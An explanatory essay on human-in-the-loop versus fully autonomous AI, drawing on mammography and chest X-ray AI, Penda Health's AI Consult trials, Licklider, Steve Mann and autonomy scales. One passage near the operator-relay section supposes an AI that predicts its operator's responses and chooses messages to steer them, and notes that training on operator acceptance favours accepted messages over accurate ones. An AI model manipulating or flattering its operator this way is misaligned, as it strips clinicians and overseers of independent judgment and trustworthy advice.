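# Human-in-the-Loop AI as Joint Human-Machine Intelligence, and How It Differs from Fully Autonomous AI

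## Feedback loops, operators and the idea of a human-computer partnership

Human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that needs a person to help produce its result. In the strictest version, the system only takes in data, computes and reports to a person, who decides and acts. The outcome is the joint work of the two, and some researchers call the combination humanistic intelligence. Fully autonomous AI, by contrast, is given a goal and then chooses and carries out its own actions, without needing anyone to take part while it runs. Many products fall between the two, and engineers have drawn up scales of autonomy to grade them. The classic statement of the hope that a person and a computer might think as partners dates from 1960, before most of the technology existed.

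### One scan, four arrangements

In Germany's national breast screening programme, doctors make all the judgements, using X-ray images taken by a machine. Two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) independently read four images of each woman. If either finds them suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion stands, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

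Software can also alert the doctor. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on radiologists at 12 German sites who could choose to use a program from the Berlin company Vara. The program has a "safety net" feature that works after the radiologist has read the images. If she judges them unsuspicious but the model rates them highly suspicious, the program shows an alert and marks the doubtful region, and she accepts or rejects the alert. In the AI group's 260,739 examinations, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, of which 204 led to a cancer diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, because radiologists decided case by case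 whether to use the program, and Vara employees co-wrote the paper.

In a different design, the software writes the report and the doctor approves it. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital workflow in which a system drafts a chest X-ray report and sends it to the radiologist's workstation. The radiologist pastes it in, which takes about three seconds from start to finish, and edits it where needed. A senior physician must sign each report electronically before it goes out. Aidoc (2026), a vendor of medical AI, announced a similar drafting product for American hospitals and promised that clinicians would keep final approval. Unlike an alert, which reaches a doctor who has already formed a view of the images, a draft arrives first and becomes the starting point for the doctor's judgement.

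Finally, the software can finish the case alone. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported in September that Vara had obtained European certification for a mode in which the AI reports clearly normal screening examinations without a radiologist reading them. Every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that Oxipit already had a European certificate for reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality, but they interpret British law as forbidding this because a human operator must sign each report. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) covers a study of 8,391 patients at two British hospital sites where software discharged people with benign skin lesions without a clinician reviewing the decision.

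The evidence for letting software clear mammograms alone is thinner than the evidence for alerts. The software tagged 56.7 per cent of all examinations as normal. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read these, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the group without AI, and recalls 15 per cent lower. But the data came from a programme in which radiologists did read those examinations, and in the AI group they found 20 cancers among them. Constantin makes the same point about Vara's certificate, noting that the company's main study tested another mode.

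### The loop and who closes it

In a feedback loop, the effects of one cycle become the input of the next. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes such a loop in an automated system, where sensors record the environment, an algorithm turns the data into a result, and the result serves as a command that changes the environment. In screening, the sensor is the X-ray machine, the result is a judgement of how suspicious the images look, and the command is a recall or an all-clear. A recall produces new images, and the cycle starts again.

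The operator is the person who uses the system while it runs and decides or acts with its help, here the radiologist. The arrangements differ in whether the operator must act before a result leads to a command. If not, the software has action authority, meaning permission and the technical ability to change something in the world without further action by a person. The alerting program has no such authority, since nothing follows from an alert that the radiologist rejects. The drafting program has none either, because its text stays on the workstation until somebody signs it. Vara's autonomous mode has authority only to report an examination as normal.

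That is still far from what engineers now call an agent, an AI system with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages. A screening agent might fetch a woman's earlier images, book her follow-up appointment and write to her family doctor, working out the steps as it went. Designers often have agents ask for the user's approval along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer, because the person who wanted the job done must also stop it going wrong.

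A person is *in* the loop if she must act or approve before anything happens, *on* the loop if she can watch and intervene, and *out* of the loop if she has no part while the system runs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) specifies that someone is on the loop when the process produces decisions by default without her, but she can prevent, change or override them. One way to tell whether someone is in or on the loop is to consider what happens if she does nothing. If the signing physician does nothing, no report goes out, so she is in the loop. Nash and colleagues sketch a chest X-ray service in which normal reports go out automatically and the treating clinician may request a radiologist's review. If that clinician does nothing, the automatic report stands, so he is on the loop.

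Whether a human is in the loop can depend on whether one looks at a single case or the whole system. The radiologist is out of the loop for a single mammogram that Vara's system clears. Vara also describes a monitoring system that tracks hardware changes and daily performance at each screening site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the signals leave set limits. The company presents this as continuous human oversight, although by its own account the monitoring system makes the switch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, *over* the loop, for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance, and warns that they notice harm to individuals late.

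### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

All of this concerns systems in use, but machine-learning researchers often use "human-in-the-loop" to mean something else. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) points out that the term often refers to interactive training, where a person's input improves the model. This training loop has two well-known forms.

Active learning directs labelling effort to the examples likely to improve a model most. Labelling a mammogram, for instance, takes a radiologist's time, so the algorithm selects which images to label, typically those for which the model's predictions are least certain. A radiologist labels them, developers retrain the model on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. *VILOD* (2025), a paper on a labelling tool for object detection, describes a common variant in which the model proposes labels and people correct them.

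In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for shaping chatbots, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores give an even chance and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. After this training, the chatbot answers questions that the raters never see.

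In the operating loop, the person contributes to every result. A radiologist who rejects an alert decides what happens to the patient that day, whether or not the model ever learns from the rejection. Feedback also runs from the machine to the person, the reverse of its direction in training.

One click can serve both loops. If Vara stored that rejection as a label, it could also change the next version of the model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces the mixing of the two loops to three traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop is the user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises consequential acts, and in machine learning, it is the person whose interactions train the model. The simplest way to tell the loops apart is to remove the people once the model is finished. If it still produces results, the people were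 only in the training loop. Joint human-machine intelligence concerns the operating loop, because that is the only place where a person and a machine work on the same case.

Even within the operating loop, the vocabulary is unsettled. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) reserves "human-in-the-loop" for work that the machine mostly does, such as flagging suspicious transactions for people to confirm. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" where the person leads, as when a physician picks and adapts a treatment plan from candidates that the AI generates. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts that training is a real loop but objects to inverting the phrase, because doing so reduces many kinds of human-machine combination to differences along a single dimension. The objection has force, since a doctor who gets an alert and a doctor who gets a draft are both in the loop but do quite different mental work.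 The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop work well for describing who can stop what, but they don't measure what the person contributes.

### Licklider's symbiosis

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology for *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His example was the fig tree, which depends on one insect for pollination. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree, and neither can live without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to be coupled as tightly as that, and he said that no such partnership yet existed.

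Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two kinds of system that already existed. In the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed from J. D. North, the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In the semi-automatic system, the designers set out to automate everything, and the people who remain do what proved infeasible to automate. They are there, in his words, "more to help than to be helped". He also foresaw a stage after symbiosis in which machines alone would do most of the thinking.

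Autonomous triage in screening partly resembles a semi-automatic system, since radiologists receive whatever the software could not clear. Nash and colleagues fear that, with chest X-rays, this would leave doctors with a harder and more tiring caseload and so few normal images that their sense of normal drifts. The human partners in Licklider's symbiosis also handle rare cases and fill gaps in the program, so leftover work does not by itself rule out symbiosis. The difference is that they also lead the work, setting the goals, forming the hypotheses, asking the questions, fixing the criteria and judging what the machine produces. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data, runs simulations, plots graphs and does the routine work between decisions. It may also make elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action where the statistics allow. Licklider expected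 it to play a secondary role in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant.

Licklider expected a gain partly because of what he had seen in his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had six experimental measurements of how the intelligibility of speech depends on background noise, and no two experimenters had defined the noise ratio the same way. He spent several hours making the data comparable, and then saw the answer in seconds. He also admitted that he had chosen problems more by whether the clerical work was feasible than by whether he was intellectually capable of solving them. This suggests that a machine for the clerical work would change which questions people ask as well as how fast they answer them. Licklider was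 the only subject and acknowledged that the sample was inadequate, so the study illustrates his argument well but is weak evidence for it.

The other part of the argument was that the partners differ. People are slow and error-prone but flexible, and can change their plans as new information comes in. The computers of 1960 were fast and accurate but did only what a programmer had foreseen. One obstacle he stressed was language, since people can be given a goal but computers had to be given each step. Another was the slow exchange between person and computer. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and gets 20 feet of printout next week, after the battle is over. Computers therefore had to be useful while people were still working out what the problem was, an aim that Douglas Engelbart took up soon afterwards.

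Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much problem solving of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He also hedged the division of labour, saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

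At the end of 2023, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy reviewed these forecasts in *Licklider 1960* (Karpathy, 2023). He thought Licklider was right to expect a long period of augmentation, but badly wrong on details such as speech recognition, which Licklider had thought was about five years away. In Karpathy's account, computers did the busywork and people did the thinking for more than six decades, and language models had begun to do some of the thinking only in the year or so before he wrote. Licklider's case for partnership depended on people and computers being good at different things, so machines that form hypotheses and judge results weaken it.

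## AI that only gives feedback to a human operator

Licklider sorted partnerships by which partner does which part of the thinking. One can also sort them by who acts. Feedback-only AI is at one end of that scale because it never acts itself. Its outputs go only to an operator, so it affects the world only through that person's actions. A parking sensor is too simple to count as AI, but it works the same way. It beeps faster as the car nears the wall, and the driver brakes. An automatic emergency brake may use the same sensor, but it is not feedback-only because it stops the car itself.

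### The loop in symbols

Let s be the situation, m the machine's message and a the person's act. Write a₀ for the person's previous act and s′ for the situation that comes next. One turn of the loop then has three steps:

- m = f(s, a₀): the message depends on the situation and on what the person last did.
- a = g(s, m): the person's act depends on the situation and on the message.
- s′ = h(s, a): the next situation depends on the present one and on the person's act.

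AI that only gives feedback is defined by the last line, in which m does not appear. For the emergency brake, that line would be s′ = h(s, a, m), because the machine's output changes the situation directly. The function h also covers changes that happen on their own, such as a fever that rises overnight.

The letter s stands for both partners' information, but each may have information that the other lacks. The machine has only what sensors measure or people type in, while the person can see and hear for herself.

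Two thought experiments help to check whether a real system fits this category. The first tests for action authority by removing the person. In a system that fits, the software may go on producing messages, but they change nothing. The second tests whose task it is by removing the AI. The person should be able to carry on, perhaps less well, as a driver can still park without a parking sensor. A clerk who only confirms transactions flagged by software would have nothing to do without it, so the task belongs to the machine, even if the clerk makes every final decision.

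### Steve Mann's humanistic intelligence

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who has built and worn computers for decades, used the term "humanistic intelligence" in *Wearable Computing* (Mann, 2001) for what emerges when a person is part of a computer's feedback loop and the two are "inextricably intertwined". In 2013 he, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil restated the definition to say that the intelligence arises *because of* the human in the loop. They also predicted that a wearable computer as intelligent as a brain would produce superhuman intelligence in a single "cyborg" being, but the definition does not depend on that prediction.

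Mann contrasted this with the usual aim of AI. He argued that people should become intelligent through something like prostheses instead of giving way to intelligent machines, and that engineers should work on "smart people" before smart rooms and smart toilets. He also disliked the term "human-computer interaction" because it treats the human and the computer as separate entities. He wrote that in a successful device, the computer uses the person's mind and body as a peripheral, just as the person uses the computer.

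*Humanistic Intelligence* describes Mann's radar clothing, in which a radar set detects movement behind him and a processor turns the signal into vibrations on his back. When somebody approaches from behind, he feels a pressure that is very faint at 20 or 30 metres, stronger at 10, and hard to ignore when the person is close enough to stab him. If the person comes from the left, he feels it on the left. Most things behind a walking person, such as parked cars, are receding, so the processor can pick out the few that are getting closer. This is sensory substitution, in which a device delivers information from a missing sense through a working one. It is also a feedback-only loop, because the device only applies pressure and the wearer decides whether to turn round or walk faster, which changes the distance and so the pressure he feels next.

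Mann specified three modes in which such a device operates. *Constancy* means that it is always on and ready to interact. A calculator left running in a pocket doesn't qualify, because its owner must take it out to use it. The radar must be constant because its wearer can't know when to check whether someone is creeping up. *Augmentation* means that computing is not the main task, so the device must help the wearer without distracting him from, for example, walking down the stairs. *Mediation* means that the device can alter or block what the wearer perceives. Mann's examples include glasses that replace billboards with something useful. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2019), he also described a welding display that dims the dazzling parts of the scene and brightens the dark ones.

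Mediation changes the loop more than the other modes do. The wearer of the radar clothing can look over his shoulder to check, but a welder who sees the work only through the display has no other view of it. His action therefore depends only on the message, and a = g(s, m) becomes a = g(m).

Mann also listed six signal paths, each of which gives the device an attribute.

| Attribute | Path | In the radar clothing |
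|---|---|---|
| Unmonopolizing | Surroundings to person | The wearer still sees and hears the street |
| Unrestrictive | Person to surroundings | He can walk, talk or run while using it |
| Attentive | Surroundings to computer | The radar picks up movement behind him |
| Observable | Computer to person | He can feel the signal at any moment |
| Controllable | Person to computer | He can take control whenever he wants |
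| Communicative | Computer to surroundings | He can use it to contact other people |

The first five paths correspond to terms in the equations, but the communicative path does not, and a feedback-only device may use it only when the person tells it to. Mann did not always keep to that limit. He proposed dividing the wearer's heart rate by footstep rate as a rough sign of distress, since a robber's victim stands still with a racing heart. Once the software or the wearer detects distress, the clothing can open a live video channel to friends and relatives. If the wearer opens the channel by pressing a button, the system is feedback-only, but if the software opens it, the system has action authority. Mann's definition of "controllable" also allows automated processes as long as the user can override them, which puts the user on the loop. Humanistic intelligence is therefore a wider concept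 than feedback-only AI, and it concerns how closely person and machine work together more than which of them acts.

Mann's experience also complicates the test of taking away the AI. After years of wearing his apparatus, he relied on it to see properly, and he wrote that removing it would put him in danger of tripping. "Perhaps less well" can therefore come to mean much worse than before the person had the device. However, Mann was mostly describing himself. In 2001 he thought that he and at most a dozen or so students might be the only people living continuously in a computer-mediated reality. Learning what feedback does for ordinary workers requires a system with more users.

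### AI Consult in Nairobi

Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. As she recalls in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a yellow box appeared on her screen with a message to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The software flagged the heart rate in his record, but it could not listen to his heart, so Njeri had to find the whoosh herself.

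The tool is AI Consult, and Njeri's employer, Penda Health, runs it in a network of 16 primary care clinics. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The accompanying instructions contain Kenyan guidelines and worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

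- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Small choices about timing mattered. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick later because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

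A clinician must click past a red alert before she can continue, but she may then leave her plan unchanged. The software therefore has a little control over her screen but none over the patient's treatment. If the record system blocked a prescription until the alert turned green, the software could veto treatment and would no longer be feedback-only.

For the study, Penda gave a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. For the second group, the software ran in "shadow mode", assessing the record and logging its warnings without showing them to anyone. This put both removal tests into practice, because the clinicians worked without the AI and the AI's unseen warnings changed nothing. One patient in this group, a young adult with chest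 pain and a racing heart, died. The software had logged several red alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly sampled visits on a five-point scale, without knowing which visits had involved AI. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

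| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided | Implied error rate, without and with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 | 35% and 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 | 57% and 49% |

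The last column is calculated from the other two. If R is the relative reduction and N is the number of visits per error avoided, the error rate without the tool is 1/(N × R). For diagnosis, that is 1/(18.1 × 0.16), or about 35 per cent. Even with AI Consult, then, the raters found a treatment error in about half of all visits.

Putting warnings on a screen achieved little by itself. In the first month treatment errors fell by only 4.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. At the start, clinicians with access left 35 to 40 per cent of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as those who could not see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, sent colleagues to coach the clinicians and showed each one how her rate compared with her peers'. The unresolved share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with access and stayed at 40 per cent among the others.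 Clinicians with access also began to avoid problems before any warning appeared, and the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent. The feedback had changed g, the person's way of responding in the loop, as well as individual acts.

The measurements have weaknesses. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. The raters judged records, not patients, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the gain may be better note-taking. The colours were also a rough guide. Raters found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits that ended on red for treatment, but also in 34 per cent of those that ended on green. Visits with AI Consult took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3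 per cent of the others said they felt no better. The difference was not significant, and about 60 per cent of patients gave no answer. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters.

A later trial had different funding and measured patient outcomes directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 per cent without. After adjustment for differences between clinicians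 and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and the results are stronger evidence against an effect that large than against a small one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

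The trial confirmed that clinicians with AI Consult wrote better records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians was also more likely to judge these clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 716. Penda had added no incentives to use the tool this time, and as a result much of the good advice did not affect patients' care.

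The two studies are good evidence that feedback improves what clinicians write down and decide, but they do not settle whether patients recover better. Neither study included patients treated by the software alone, so they cannot show whether a clinician working with the software does better than the software by itself.

### Questions, drafts and shared initiative

In Penda's earlier version of AI Consult, from February 2024, the clinician clicked a button and chose what she wanted feedback on. Software that only answers questions has no action authority, so it meets the definition of feedback-only AI, but it lacks a standing loop. Its feedback depends on what the operator thinks to ask, and Njeri had no reason to ask about the heart of a baby with a cold. According to Korom and colleagues, clinicians used the earlier version in only about 60 per cent of visits. Running the software in the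 background removes the need to ask, but clinicians still have to type in the details. Three of the 12 patient safety reports filed during the study concerned visits where the necessary detail never reached the record or the patient left early, so no warning could have helped.

A drafting system produces finished work for the operator to accept, such as the chest X-ray reports that wait for a physician's signature. Unlike a warning, which the operator can ignore and keep her own plan, a draft puts the machine's plan into effect if she approves it without checking. AI Consult is slightly like a drafting system, because the version in the trial let clinicians copy parts of its suggestions into their notes.

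In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the AI can take the lead. A calendar program might read an email about a meeting and, depending on how likely the user is to want an appointment, do nothing, ask her or book it. The program is feedback-only when it asks and has action authority when it books, so each function of such an interface needs its own label. AI Consult is only partly mixed-initiative because it can start an exchange but cannot take action.

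### Operators who only pass the message on

Under this definition, the AI's influence must pass through the operator, but it can be weak or strong. The AI is useless if the operator's action never depends on m. If the action depends only on m, the operator only relays it, and the joint system behaves just like a machine that acts by itself.

One-click acceptance can fall anywhere between these extremes. Suppose a program proposes a drug and the clinician clicks "accept". The program is feedback-only because nothing happens without the click, but her contribution depends on what she would do with a bad proposal. Dismissing a red alert in AI Consult also takes one click, but clicking without reading there discards the machine's advice instead of carrying it out. Designers can therefore limit the damage from a careless click by choosing whether it carries out the human's plan or the machine's.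 The definition of feedback-only AI no longer fits when one click starts a chain of actions. Mann mentions a program that opens all 50 highlighted documents after the user presses Enter by accident. Similarly, when an operator approves 50 steps at once, the software has action authority over every step she has not seen.

A driver who obeys every navigation prompt also acts as a relay for the choice of route, but she steers, brakes and watches for cyclists without prompts. Even on the route, her obedience proves little about whether she uses her own judgment, because someone who checks every prompt and finds it sensible drives exactly like someone who checks nothing. They drive differently only when a prompt is wrong, for instance when it directs the car into a closed road. Disobedience proves little about judgment either, since the clinicians in the Kenyan trial passed over so much sound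 advice.

The informative case is therefore how operators respond to wrong messages, and Penda's clinics provide some data. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the on-request version was in use. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations, or 58 per cent, appeared in the final notes. Across all the records, clinicians changed their notes after seeing the feedback in only 38 per cent. In 118 cases the feedback fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. An earlier audit by Penda had found no harmful output in 99 cases. If the true rate was the 7.8 per cent found in the physician review, an audit of that size would find none by chance about once in 3,000 times, so the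 reviewers probably applied different standards or the tool had changed. Either way, software with no authority to act had put bad advice into patients' records through the clinicians who read it. Some of this may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Bad advice of this kind is accidental, but persuasion is a harder case because the system is built or trained to influence its operator. Suppose a system could predict g, how its operator responds to each possible message. It could then select the message that leads to a particular act instead of the one that best describes the situation. The operator would still perform every act, but the machine would in effect have chosen the outcome. This reverses Licklider's mechanically extended man, because the person would become an extension of the machine.

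This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train a model on whether operators accept its messages, the training favours messages that operators are likely to accept, whether or not they are accurate. Such data are easy to collect. Clinicians using AI Consult rated about one response in eight, and 94.5 per cent of those ratings were a thumbs-up. Penda used a general model and adjusted only the instructions, so the ratings did not train the model, but a developer with the same data could train a model on them.

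Every warning is meant to change what somebody does. Penda wanted clinicians to heed red alerts and ranked them on whether they did, so influence alone can't disqualify a system. A better test is whether the message would have been different if the situation had been different. Njeri's yellow alert depended on the baby's heart rate, which she could check with a stethoscope. Flattery and false urgency fail the test because they work the same way whatever is wrong with the patient. The test is incomplete because a system that sends only true messages can still steer its operator by choosing which truths to send. The operator's main protection is then her own view of the situation, which she lacks if, like Mann's welder, she sees the world only through the device.

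## What changes when the AI acts on its own

An operator who only relays the machine's messages could be replaced by a cable. Fully autonomous AI works much like that, with the software's output going straight to the brake, the bank account or the server. In the feedback loop's notation, the machine's message m replaces the person's act a, so s′ = h(s, a) becomes s′ = h(s, m).

Fully autonomous AI in this sense needs no person in the operating loop, though people still set its goal and may watch it work. Other definitions are stricter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the terminology, includes a scale whose top level is a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Under the first definition, a system can be fully autonomous at one task, as Vara's software is when it clears a mammogram that no radiologist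 reads.

### Five dimensions of autonomy

The word "autonomy" covers at least five things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

| Dimension | AI Consult | Vara's autonomous mode | Waymo's robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The clinician | The screening programme | The passenger, by choosing a destination |
| Who chooses the steps | The clinician, with suggestions | The software, within one fixed task | The software |
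| Who has action authority | The clinician | The software, for normal reports only | The software |
| How long it runs unchecked | It never acts | Until the next performance check | Whole trips, unless it requests advice |
| Who can stop it | The clinician, by keeping her plan | The company's monitoring system | The company and the road authorities |

It makes little sense to ask whether a thermostat is more autonomous than a coding agent that must ask permission before running each command. The thermostat has action authority and can run for years unchecked, but its owner sets the temperature and it can only switch the heating on and off. The coding agent may work out a 200-step plan, but it has no action authority.

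*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on which tools the agent has. An agent that does sums in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. Developers can therefore limit a system by taking away tools or, separately, by making it consult its user.

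### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control vehicles and robot arms on the seabed from a distance, and how much of that control a computer could take over. A program from their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows the kind of shared control they had in mind. The operator taught a robot arm to grip a nut, turn it and pull. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. The arm had action authority only until the nut came free, when control went back to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

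Their scale has ten levels, which run in the commonly cited version roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
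8. The computer acts and informs the person only if she asks.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it.
10. The computer does everything and ignores the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are feedback-only. At level 5, the machine performs the action, but the person is still in the loop. The machine first gains authority to act on its own at level 6, where it acts unless the person objects.

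The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 2 to level 4, the number of options changes. From 4 to 7, the rules for acting change. From 7 to 9, only the reporting changes, and the machine acts just as freely at each level. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. AI Consult automates much of the analysis and part of the decision, but little of the information gathering and none of the action. A mammography alert automates more of the information gathering, because the X-ray machine collects the data. In this model, feedback-only AI is any system that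 doesn't automate the action stage, however much it automates the other three. A designer can therefore automate much of a task without giving the machine any control over what happens.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require them to coordinate in new ways. In a mild example of this, Penda's clinicians wrote longer notes for AI Consult.

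### One coding task at five levels

Sheridan's scale describes a single decision, but an AI agent makes hundreds in a row. Feng and colleagues instead grade agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate their five levels with a research report on the economic effects of generative AI, but the levels apply equally well to programming. Suppose a clinic's booking website shows appointment times off by an hour after the clocks change, and a programmer has an agent that can read, write and run code.

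| Level and user's role | How the repair goes | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | She finds the fault and plans the repair. The agent explains a function or suggests a line when she wants one | Nothing happens unless she invokes or approves it |
| 2. Collaborator | They agree a plan. She rewrites the time conversion while the agent writes tests | She can edit the agent's work or take it over |
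| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and writes most of the repair, and asks her whether to correct existing bookings too | She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent does the whole job, stopping only for a database password and for permission to update the live site | She says yes or no at the points that need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent finds the fault, repairs it and updates the live site | She can read the log or shut everything off |

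At Level 1, "operator" has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this discussion.

The model and tools are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of a more capable model. As of June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3, the coding agent Devin at Level 4, and two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at Level 5. Other work has adopted the scale, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which calls for stricter governance at each higher level.

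The scale is an imperfect measure of human involvement because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". An agent that waits for approval at Level 4 may therefore be waiting for another program. Even a low level guarantees only that a user is involved, and that user may not be a person.

The other complication is how they propose to measure autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it falls short of a pass mark, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But an agent may need help because its designers made it wait or because it isn't good enough, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. A weak model with free access to the live website could be graded Level 2, which would mislead anyone worried about what it might do to the website.

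Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent got a new tool or environment. They point out that a Level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as a Level 5 agent that does it without approval.

### Robotaxis and the people who advise them

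Robotaxis reverse the feedback-only arrangement, with the machine driving and the person advising. When the software in a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for advice to a remote assistant, who may be in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. The software can use or reject the advice. In one of Waymo's published examples, an assistant suggests a path and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter it. The three equations of the feedback loop still hold with the partners swapped. Now m is the person's message and a is the car's act, so the person affects the road only through the car.

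In February 2026 the American senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies asking what their remote staff do, and their answers differed. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the driverless-truck company's staff can offer advice but cannot steer, and that a truck that gets no answer would do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff can also approve manoeuvres that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. Tesla said that, as a last resort, a person can take direct control of the car at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

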